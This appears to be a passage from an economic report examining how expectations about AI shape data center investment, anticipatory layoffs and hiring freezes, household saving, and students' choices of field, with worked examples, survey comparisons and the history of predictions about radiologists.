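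If a utility builds power lines and a plant for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. Even a data center that covers the cost of its own power supply can raise electricity prices for its neighbors at first, because demand rises as soon as it opens and a new power plant takes years to build.

Speculative requests for grid connections make planners more likely to overestimate demand for power. A developer who wants to build one data center may apply in five places and keep whichever connection comes first. If each application is for one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, planners see five gigawatts of demand where there will be only one. They could then build far too much, as utilities in the American Northwest did in the 1970s, or keep a factory waiting behind data centers that nobody will build. A large deposit that developers lose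 if they withdraw would discourage these applications at little cost to serious builders.

AI may also be displacing other investment. According to Knightley, business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from late 2024 to early 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* that investment in equipment other than computers and communications fell by 17% in the last quarter of 2025. Construction of business structures other than data centers has also fallen since the start of 2025, according to Baker.

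AI investment explains only part of this. Knightley notes that construction of chip factories declined after a government subsidy program ended, and high interest rates would have held back home building anyway. Baker also doubts the common view that AI borrowing explains most of the ten-year Treasury yield's rise of about one percentage point over the past year. The case for displacement is strongest where AI companies and others need the same workers or parts.

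### If demand arrives three years late

Suppose that a company builds a $10 billion data center and no customers come for three years. As at Alphabet, 65% of the money goes to servers and networking equipment and 35% to the building. The equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value each year and the building 3%. After three years, the equipment is worth $2.7 billion and the building $3.2 billion, a total of $5.9 billion. Who bears the loss depends on how much the company borrowed, here at 6% interest that it can't pay until customers arrive:

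| Borrowed at the start | Owed after three years | Owners lose | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $4.1 billion of $10 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $6.0 billion | All of their $5 billion | Almost nothing |
| $8 billion | $9.5 billion | All of their $2 billion | $3.6 billion |

If the equipment lasts six years instead of four, the data center is still worth about $7 billion after three years. Even so, customers who arrive late will want 2029 chips rather than 2026 ones. The building and its power connection will still be useful.

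Even in the extreme case of a data center standing empty, a company as large as Alphabet could repay its lenders out of its advertising profits, and its shareholders would bear the loss. Lenders face more risk when a project's only income is rent from a single lab, or when the owner has borrowed nearly the whole cost.

Spending could also fall sharply even if AI raises productivity as much as companies expected. In one of Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, companies correctly anticipate a jump in productivity, and no further jumps follow. Once they have built the capacity they want, they need to spend only $441 billion a year after 2030 to replace what wears out. That is about $650 billion less than the estimate for 2027, a drop equal to 2% of GDP. Construction workers and equipment makers could lose their jobs even if the data centers were full.

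If AI investment disappeared, much of the direct damage would fall outside the United States. Imports limit how much this investment adds to American growth, so they also limit how much its loss would subtract. The United States and China account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so exporters such as Taiwan and South Korea would have few other buyers.

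Americans would feel a crash more through their savings. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If share prices fell enough to make them $10 trillion poorer, they would spend $150 billion less, about 0.5% of GDP. This would be painful, but a severe recession would probably also require heavy losses among lenders, which is why the Bank of England worries about opaque debt.

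In October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, with AI investment offsetting the effects of war and expensive oil (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Its forecast of 3.4% for 2027 already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate. But the companies building data centers are planning for the boom to continue. Amazon, for instance, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If the IMF is right about demand, some of the new capacity will stand idle. An IMF official also listed an AI-related fall in share prices among the main risks, alongside rising bond yields and cyberattacks.

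### The case for building early

Building too little also causes problems. If AI becomes much more useful in 2029 and data centers take three years to plan and connect, companies that waited for proof will have nothing to sell until 2032. Prices would rise, and small firms, schools and poorer countries would probably be the first to go without. Jessica Wachter warns against overlearning the lesson of the fiber boom, because "there's also such a thing as investing too little." She says all of those cables are in use today, although Odlyzko's contacts in the industry believed much of the fiber never carried traffic.

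The strength of this argument depends on the asset. Land, buildings and power connections take longest to arrange and lose value slowly, so having them ready early is an inexpensive precaution. In the example above, the building lost 9% of its value over three idle years, while the equipment lost 58%. A company could therefore prepare the site now and add chips as customers sign up. But rivals may have reserved the chips by then, and fear of this helps explain why Alphabet and others commit to purchases years ahead.

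Power plants and power lines can serve other customers if the data centers are never built. Chips have fewer other uses, and a surplus of them could help a lab build a superhuman AI system before anyone knows how to make it safe.

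## Layoffs and hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI

Companies can cut staff because of what they expect AI to do. Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and names AI among the reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in a factory or warehouse by 2030, so the plan rests at least partly on a forecast. Survey estimates of how common such cuts are vary widely.

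### A survey in which most companies cut early

Some of the highest figures come from Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*. In December 2025 they surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* gives the breakdown:

| What the company did | Share |
|---|---|
| Made low to moderate staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
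| Made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large staff cuts because of AI it had actually put to use | 2% |

The "thirty times" in the title of the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) comes from dividing the 60% in the first two rows by the 2% in the last. This exaggerates the difference, because only the 60% includes small cuts. For large cuts alone, the ratio is about ten to one. If each executive could choose only one answer, at most 9% made smaller cuts after putting AI to use, so cuts made in anticipation of AI would still be more than five times as common.

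The institute also states that nearly 90% of companies have "reduced or frozen hiring", a figure that seems to combine companies that cut staff with those that hired less. It is unclear how many of the cuts have happened. Work Forward quotes Davenport and Srinivasan as writing that companies had "already made" them, but according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, their full report refers to "actual or planned" reductions.

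Davenport and Srinivasan founded the institute, which sells advice on AI. Its sponsor, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet*, is Scaled Agile, which sells a system for adopting AI. The report recommends that companies train their leaders and measure what AI earns them, which is close to what both organizations offer. The numbers may still be right, but these commercial interests are a reason to look for figures from other sources.

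### Surveys with better samples

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks and aimed for samples that represent each economy. In Britain and the United States, the survey teams telephone executives to confirm who they are and don't pay them for answering. These practices help keep out impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of groups such as executives in research the paper cites.

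More than 90% of these executives reported that AI had not changed employment at their company over the past three years. The average effect was close to zero, ranging from a fall of 0.14% in Britain to a rise of 0.32% in Australia. Over the next three years, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American workers asked the same question expected a rise of 0.5%.

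The question about the past could miss staffing decisions made in anticipation of AI, because an executive who left a job vacant for that reason might still answer that AI has had no effect so far. The question about the future is more useful here. Only 26% of executives expected AI to reduce employment at their company within three years, and a company that doesn't expect this has little reason to cut staff in advance. The 60% in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey therefore can't describe the typical company in these four countries, though it may describe large companies that have invested heavily in AI.

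Larger companies seem more likely to expect AI to reduce their staff. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives in late 2025. Companies with at least 500 workers expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected little change or slight growth. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer jobs, less than 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error of roughly 240,000. Half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles.

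Other surveys fall in between. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs found that 11% of companies overall, and 31% of those in technology, media and communications, were linking layoffs to AI (reported in Fortune, 2025). Nearly a third of the companies in a Chief Executive Group survey had reduced staff because of AI, according to Mourgelas. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the surveys reached very different companies.

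### How well companies predict their own cuts

In a summer 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year. In the next year's survey, only 14% reported that it had, and two thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Yet 39% now expect a reduction over the next year.

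Some of the gap could come from a change in who answered. But Vanessa Parli, who helps run the Stanford institute behind an annual report on AI, told CIO Dive that expected staff cuts had exceeded actual ones in the past too. The wording of these questions also encourages high answers. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives in a survey by the consulting firm Mercer expected at least some staff reduction from AI and automation within two years. That figure includes any who expected to cut only one job.

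Managers may also overestimate how much AI is already helping them. Executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey reported larger productivity gains than their own revenue and staffing figures implied. John Graham, who worked on the study, told Fortune (2026) that the gains executives see are more of a wish than a fact. The researchers think much of the gap will close as revenue catches up. Until then, a manager who plans staffing around the perceived gains risks cutting people the company still needs.

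### Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI counts from Human Resources Director:

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
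| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A few large announcements can dominate a month's count of job cuts attributed to AI, so a 16-fold rise between October and November does not mean that companies became 16 times better at using AI. The count also includes plans that companies will carry out over years or may never carry out. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 may therefore account for much of the month's AI total.

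The count also leaves out jobs that companies never fill. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to shrink their workforce how this would happen, and the firms expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If the same held in the United States, only about 167,000 of the 502,000 jobs in Baslandze and colleagues' estimate would disappear through dismissals or other departures. That is close to the number of job cuts employers have attributed to AI this year, although the match may be a coincidence. Goldman Sachs, which includes slower hiring in its estimate, finds that AI lowered American job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year and added 0.1 percentage points to unemployment (*AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*).

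### AI as a pretext

Employers have several reasons to use AI as a pretext for layoffs. The journalist Robert Armstrong, quoted in Work Forward, notes that blaming AI sounds better than admitting to protecting profit margins and is politically safer than blaming President Trump's tariffs. Work Forward adds that some chief executives tie layoffs to AI to frighten the remaining staff into using it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February that there was "some AI washing" alongside real displacement, but that he didn't know how much (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). An economist at the labor data firm Lightcast told Human Resources Director that the firm's data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

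In the Challenger figures, job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% while total cuts fell by 41%, though more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. Outside government, cuts for reasons other than AI also fell sharply. Employers relabeling ordinary layoffs as AI cuts would produce this pattern, but so would an improvement in retail and warehousing, where cuts fell by 77%.

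Microsoft and Meta have said that they needed to reduce staff to free up cash for AI, Angelo reports. These cuts neither replace workers with AI nor use AI as a pretext. The dismissed workers' tasks may have nothing to do with AI, but the companies are still acting on an expectation, because they need the money for data centers that they hope will pay off later.

If companies blame AI for layoffs mainly to please investors, it doesn't work very well. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of AI-related layoffs at American public companies over five years, in which share prices hardly reacted on average. Managers might still expect a reward, especially after the payments company Block cut staff and its share price jumped.

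### Why a company might freeze hiring first

Freezing hiring is usually a cheaper way to prepare for AI than dismissing people, because a company can reopen a vacancy. Suppose a support worker earns $50,000 a year and does work worth $60,000. Finding and training a new worker costs $8,000, and dismissing one costs $15,000 in severance and lost knowledge. AI may be able to do the job from next year. If it can, the company will dismiss whoever holds the job, and if it can't, the company will fill any vacancy. The table gives the company's average gain or loss from each choice:

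| Chance that AI can do the job next year | After a worker quits: hire another | After a worker quits: leave the job vacant | Current worker: keep | Current worker: dismiss now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$1,000 | −$6,400 | $7,000 | −$21,400 |
| 60% | −$7,000 | −$3,200 | $1,000 | −$18,200 |
| 100% | −$13,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | −$15,000 |

In the 60% row, a new worker produces $10,000 more than the wage this year but costs $8,000 to hire, and the company has a 60% chance of paying $15,000 to dismiss them. Hiring now therefore loses $7,000 on average. Waiting loses an average of $3,200, because the company has a 40% chance of paying $8,000 to hire someone next year. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of dismissal exceeds about 43%.

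In every row of the table, dismissing a current worker early is worse for the company than keeping them, even when AI is certain to take over the job. The company gives up a year of useful work and pays for the dismissal sooner. Early layoffs make sense only for some other reason, such as a worker who already costs more than they produce or an urgent need for cash.

McKinsey's results suggest that companies should be cautious even about hiring freezes. If both surveys reached similar companies, at most 44% of those that expected cuts later made them. In this example, a forecast that unreliable barely justifies leaving the job vacant.

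Laws that make dismissal expensive protect people who already have jobs, but they also give companies a reason to stop hiring sooner. If dismissal cost $30,000 instead of $15,000, the company would leave the job vacant once the chance exceeded 26%.

### Rehiring, returns and morale

Companies that dismissed people because of AI have often had to hire again. *Human Resources Director* cites research by Careerminds, another firm that helps dismissed workers, in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% for more than half. Some said that their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human judgment than expected. In an international survey of 1,000 business leaders published in April 2025, 55% of the businesses that had laid off workers because of AI admitted making wrong decisions. AI has improved much since then, so companies that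 cut staff today may regret it less often. In the example above, the company loses $33,000 on each dismissal it reverses after a year, compared with keeping the worker.

Companies that cut staff also don't seem to get better results from AI. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported cutting staff, but the rate was nearly the same whether or not the technology had paid off, according to Angelo. The companies with the highest returns used AI to make their workers more productive. This is a correlation, and the savings from some cuts may come later. But if companies were cutting staff mainly because AI had taken over the work, we would expect more cuts where AI was working well.

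Early layoffs may also prevent the gains companies expect from AI. Ma and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, along with companies' financial results. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall, most of all when they were about job security. Employees' opinion of AI fell sharply after their company announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees viewed AI more favorably were more productive, but managers' optimism about AI in some 10,000 earnings calls was not significantly related to productivity.

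The fall after layoff announcements is reasonably good evidence that layoffs turn workers against AI. The evidence for a link to productivity is weaker, because employees of a struggling company may be gloomy about everything, including AI. Ma's conclusion that layoffs destroy the conditions for AI to work therefore goes further than the evidence supports, but the mechanism is plausible. A company often needs its support staff to explain which customer problems the software gets wrong, and people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help.

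### When everyone stops hiring beginners

Hiring freezes do the most damage to people who don't have a job yet. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2024 level, according to the Stanford report. An update of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, attributes a 16% relative decline in employment among young Americans in the most exposed occupations to generative AI, up from an earlier estimate of 13%.

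Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet dispute that AI caused the decline. According to Work Forward, they object that half of the decline had appeared by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, when companies could hardly have reorganized their work around it. This is a strong argument against present use of AI as the cause, but a weaker one against anticipation, because managers can stop hiring much faster than they can reorganize work. It would still be surprising if so many managers had formed such firm expectations within six months.

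Whatever has caused the decline so far, a general freeze on hiring beginners would later lead to a shortage of experienced workers, which no single company takes into account. Beginners often cost more than they produce at first, and a competitor can hire them away once they are useful. Suppose 100 companies each train ten beginners a year, and it takes five years to become an experienced engineer. If one company stops, the industry will have 990 new experienced engineers in five years instead of 1,000, and the company can recruit from the others. If all 100 stop, there will be no new experienced engineers to recruit. The $8,000 hiring cost in the earlier example applies only if suitable people are available, which may not be true if every company reopens its vacancies at once.

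If AI takes over the work of experienced engineers within five years, the industry will have little need for the people it didn't train. But if AI takes over only beginners' tasks, or arrives ten years late, the industry could be short of experienced engineers for years, because companies can't quickly replace five years of experience. A hiring freeze that is prudent for each company can therefore destabilize the industry. Small companies may fill part of the gap, since those in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expect technical workers to make up a larger share of their staff.

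Work Forward mentions several policies, including a tax break for employing young people, which would pay companies for some of the benefit that training brings to others. If AI then replaced the trainees, the government would have spent money on skills that employers no longer needed, but the trainees would have earned wages in the meantime.

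## How workers, students and households respond

A student who sees companies cutting entry-level jobs can choose another field, and a worker who expects AI to take over their job can save, retrain or learn to use AI. Ordinary surveys can't easily show whether beliefs about AI cause such decisions, because someone who is gloomy about AI may be gloomy about everything. To avoid this problem, researchers run information experiments, in which they tell randomly chosen groups different things about AI. Later differences between the groups should then come from what they were told.

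### Telling workers that AI could replace 14% or 47% of jobs

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, ran such an experiment in May and June 2024 with 2,399 full-time workers in the United States and 1,726 in Japan. One group read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and the other read the same sentence with 47%. Neither group learned when this might happen or who had made the estimate. Both figures originally described jobs exposed to automation, which may not disappear.

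Before reading the figure, the median respondent expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year, 20% within five years and 30% within ten. After reading it, 59% of respondents in Japan and 46% in the United States left their ten-year forecast unchanged. On average, workers raised that forecast by about 1.1 points in Japan and 0.7 in the United States for every 10 points by which the figure exceeded it. Reading 47% instead of 14% therefore raised the average forecast by less than four points in Japan and just over two in the United States.

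Among Japanese workers, 75% of those who read the higher figure were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of the other group. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups. About 70% of the Americans already used generative AI privately, compared with about a third of the Japanese, so more Japanese workers had yet to start. The higher figure did not clearly make people in either country keener to learn about AI.

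It also raised inflation expectations in Japan. Each additional percentage point of jobs that workers expected AI to replace within a year raised their inflation forecast for that year by 0.26 points. This fits the argument that expected AI gains push up prices before the economy can produce more. Aoki and colleagues attribute the rise to expected investment, but expected investment rose clearly only among workers in creative jobs. Americans did not change their inflation forecasts but expected weaker demand for their own jobs, especially if they had a degree.

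The size of that last effect is hard to believe. Among Americans with degrees, each additional point of expected job replacement lowered an index of demand for their own work by 8.3 points out of 100, so ten additional points would lower it by 83. When information barely changes a belief, dividing the change in the answers by the change in the belief can make noise look like a large effect. Economists usually want a test statistic of at least 10 to trust this method, and here it was between 5.5 and 9.5. The simple comparison of 75% with 70% is more trustworthy.

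### Reassuring workers with research

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tried to reassure people about technology's effect on jobs. In early 2019, well before ChatGPT, they surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only slightly more than a quarter worried about losing their own job to it within five years.

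One group read that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. Its text cited a study of 17 countries in which robots had not reduced the total hours people worked. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less qualified to more qualified people. A control group read neither message.

The first message reduced concern about overall unemployment by about 0.15 standard deviations. If concern follows a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 44th. People's concern about their own jobs did not fall significantly. The message about qualifications changed little, probably because almost 90% of people already expected technology to affect some groups more than others.

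The response to the first message depended on what people already believed. Those who had expected technology to reduce the value of human work or leave it unchanged became less worried about unemployment. Optimists did not become less worried, but they came to see digitalization as more desirable. On average, the message did not change people's willingness to retrain, switch occupations or accept lower pay, and it shifted different groups' policy preferences in different directions. Arntz and colleagues questioned the Americans again four weeks later but could not tell whether the effect had lasted.

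Reassurance could do harm if it led people to skip useful training, but there was no sign of that here. However, the cited study was about industrial robots, so it gives little reason to reassure an office worker about AI in 2026.

### Why worried workers expect to save less

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year. The theory of precautionary saving predicts instead that workers who fear for their jobs will save more. The finding comes from a national survey of about 1,300 American household heads, using data from December 2024 and December 2025. The estimate accounts for workers' incomes, other characteristics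 and whether their saving rate had recently fallen.

One possible reason is that worried workers were already short of money. Among workers who could afford less in 2025 than the year before, 35% expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. When Chapleau and colleagues took this into account, the effect of worry about AI became somewhat smaller and less certain. Workers who were worried about AI and could also afford less were the most likely to expect a lower saving rate.

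Workers may also expect to lose their jobs soon. Suppose someone earns $60,000 and usually saves $6,000. Fearing a layoff, this person saves $9,000 this year. The layoff then cuts next year's income to $40,000, but spending falls only to $45,000, so $5,000 comes out of savings. Someone who saves more as a precaution can therefore still expect to save less next year. The survey question doesn't measure how much people save before the expected loss, so it can't detect this precautionary saving.

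The definition of saving may matter too. Chapleau and colleagues describe the saving rate as the share of income that people save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who plans to buy shares instead of putting money in a savings account could count as saving less.

The result does not show that fear of AI reduces saving, because workers who fear AI may differ from other workers in ways that also affect their saving. A worker at a struggling company, for example, might expect both a layoff and a tight budget even if AI had nothing to do with either. Only about 10% of workers in the 2025 survey, at most 130 people, feared losing their own job to AI. The finding that worried workers over 45 were especially likely to expect a lower saving rate is based on even fewer people, so it needs confirmation from a larger survey.

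Workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely to expect their saving rate to fall, although consumption smoothing would lead optimists to save less. They may have been thinking of a raise within the year. The answers give little evidence that fear of AI has already started a race to save, as in Maresca's first model, or led workers to buy safe assets, as in the second. They are more consistent with households planning around next year's budget.

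### People who stop saving for retirement

Some people who expect transformative AI soon say they have stopped saving for old age. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, told *The Atlantic* that he had stopped because he doesn't expect the world to last that long. Elon Musk, by contrast, says retirement savings won't matter because AI will create abundance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. An essay on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. These are anecdotes from people with unusually strong views, and Musk's is a forecast rather than a report of anyone's behavior. There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how many people have changed their retirement saving or delayed having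 children because of AI.

A post on the same forum, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, proposes a compromise in which people multiply their usual savings by their estimated probability that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Someone who would normally save 20% of income and puts that probability at 60% would save 12%.

If savings become worthless when AI arrives, the rule is close to the optimum in a standard model. With log utility, someone who will live only on savings in retirement should save 13%. The figure rises to 16% if the value of additional consumption falls faster (σ = 0.5). But someone who thinks AI is likely to take people's jobs while rent and food still cost money should save more.

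Stopping retirement saving altogether is much riskier than continuing to save. Someone who stops at 35 and reaches 65 in an ordinary economy can't make up thirty years of missed contributions, while someone who saves and turns out not to need the money has given up some holidays or a better car.

### Fewer computer science students

Choosing a field of study also commits people for years, and American students are turning away from computer science. Total enrollment in American higher education hardly changed in the fall of 2026, rising by 0.2%. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) gives these changes from a year earlier:

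| Field | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information science | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |
| Health | +6.2% | +4.3% | +2.0% |

In fall 2025, computer science enrollment declined by amounts ranging from 3.6% in one group of colleges to 14.0% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling*. In spring 2026, undergraduate enrollment in the field at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower than a year earlier, according to *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

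Many students say AI has influenced their choice of what to study. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 16% of 3,801 students surveyed in October 2025 had changed their field because of AI's potential impact. Among bachelor's students, 13% had changed and 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to doing so. Participants came from an opt-in online panel, so they may not represent all students.

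Gallup did not establish which way the students had moved. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 25% of students in technology fields and 26% in vocational fields had changed because of AI. If those are the fields students are in now, many moved into technology, or between branches of it, because of AI. Moves in opposite directions also cancel out in enrollment totals. If AI leads 100 students to switch from marketing to data analysis and another 100 to switch the other way, enrollment in both fields stays the same even though 200 students have moved.

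### Whether students are avoiding AI

Goldman Sachs economists found that students have begun to avoid majors that lead to jobs at higher risk from AI. They scored more than 180 majors by the risk that AI will displace workers in the jobs graduates usually take, and found no such tendency before 2024–25. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the 2025–26 academic year, enrollment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10%, while enrollment in health care and engineering grew by about 3% on average.

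The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The think tank ranked 39 degree fields by how many tasks in graduates' usual jobs AI could help with or take over. Enrollment in the most exposed fifth rose 8% from 2017 to 2025. Computer science enrollment fell, but growth in engineering and other exposed fields more than offset the decline.

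The two analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Economic Innovation Group counts engineering among the most exposed degrees, while Goldman counts it among the safer choices. Goldman's analysis therefore treats a switch from computer science to engineering as a move away from AI, and the Economic Innovation Group's treats it as no change. Much of the 8% growth since 2017 may also predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Looking only at 2024 to 2025, the group found that more exposed degrees tended to grow more slowly, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

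Light (2026), in *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, compared course enrollment across fields within each of about 1,000 colleges. Before ChatGPT, enrollment had followed similar trends in fields with different exposure to AI. By 2025–26, a field had lost about 1.5% of its enrollment relative to one that was one standard deviation less exposed. One standard deviation is roughly the difference in exposure between sociology and computer science, so a general retreat from exposed fields would explain only a small part of the fall in computer science enrollment, although the effect is growing.

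Light also points out that students may expect lower pay in fields that use skills AI has, but that AI makes the coursework in those fields easier, which could attract students. The small decline is the net result of both effects, and Light's data can't separate them.

Part of the decline in computer science enrollment has little to do with fear of AI. Some students may have moved to data science and data analytics programs, which had grown to nearly 80,000 students by the fall of 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing landscape of postsecondary education*. Departments that depend on students from abroad would have shrunk even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. The Clearinghouse's *Fall undergraduate enrollment shows overall growth despite decline at private colleges* reports that the number of international graduate students dropped by 5.9% that fall. New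 full-time enrollment across all science, engineering and health graduate programs fell by about 10% in 2025, according to Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*.

Some computer science students prepare for AI without leaving the field. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study at one university, found that most responded to the threat by learning more, for instance by taking AI courses or considering graduate school. Others added subjects such as biology or economics. A second field is useful whether or not AI takes over programming, so adding one is less risky than abandoning computer science.

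### Fear of future AI or a weak job market

Students may leave computer science because they expect AI to write all software by 2030, or because last year's graduates couldn't find work. Only the first reason depends on the student's own expectations about AI. Goldman's economists note that students have long moved toward fields with strong hiring and pay, usually a few years later. Computer science enrollment also fell sharply after the internet bubble burst, and Light finds that the recent dip is much smaller.

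Expectations about AI can also affect students through current hiring. If employers stop hiring beginners because of what they expect AI to do, a student with no opinion about AI who sees few vacancies will respond indirectly to those expectations. Even a perfect measure of current hiring would therefore not separate the effects of expected AI from those of AI already in use.

*This Time It's Different*, by Daniel Goller, Christian Gschwendt and Stefan Wolter, examines how young people in Switzerland searched for apprenticeships online. Searches declined strongly after the release of ChatGPT and stayed lower, especially for occupations that require a lot of thinking and language skill. Employers had hardly begun to use the new software, so the first part of the decline is more likely to reflect young people's expectations than weak hiring caused by AI. But searching doesn't commit anyone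 to an occupation, so fewer searches need not mean that people chose different careers.

*Adapting to AI* (Chuan et al., 2026) describes a planned experiment that could provide better evidence, with 3,000 undergraduates at a large state university. Half will see how exposed various occupations are to generative AI and can discuss it with a chatbot, while the other half will see the same occupations without any information about AI. The study will then track students' courses, degrees and jobs until as late as 2036. Both groups face the same job market, so a difference in their choices would show the effect of the information. Part of that effect could come from learning about recent hiring rather than from expectations about future AI, because the material draws on research into what AI has already done to jobs.

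Gschwendt and Zöllner (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Continuous Learning in Career Choices*, designed an experiment in which students choose between imaginary occupations that differ in pay, use of AI, risk of automation and need for further training. The experiment can measure how much pay a student would give up for a lower risk of automation, with current wages held fixed, but people may choose differently when the occupation is real. The fall in computer science enrollment is good evidence that students are responding to something, and their own accounts suggest that AI is part of it, but nobody has yet established how much of the fall comes from expectations about future AI.

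### The advice to stop training radiologists

Medical students faced a similar choice ten years ago. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would interpret X-rays and other medical images better than radiologists could.

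The prospect of AI has discouraged some medical students from choosing radiology. Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 medical students in Canada. About two thirds expected AI to reduce the demand for radiologists, and one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI. In Britain, Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 medical students, and 49% said they were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

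The surveys were a poor guide to how many students would avoid radiology. In the United States, interest in the field had been declining before Hinton's remark, because young radiologists had trouble finding jobs. It recovered as the job market improved, and by the early 2020s training programs were filling nearly all their places. Fear of AI may have limited the recovery, but hiring at the time seems to have mattered more. The gap between the surveys and actual applications is a reason for caution about the 42% in Gallup's survey who have thought about changing field.

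Demand for radiologists grew as well. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015, or about 10% more after inflation. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, even though it used AI widely. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had about 30% fewer radiologists than it needed.

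Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI did become good at many narrow tasks, such as detecting a particular disease in a particular kind of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. The number of scans also grew as populations aged and doctors ordered more. Predicting what AI could do was therefore not enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would want.

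Radiologists' high pay also reflects the limited number of training places, so it does not prove that AI had no effect on demand. These figures are from 2025 and don't show how stronger AI will affect radiology in the 2030s. A student who starts medical school in 2026 will not finish training as a radiologist until about 2035.

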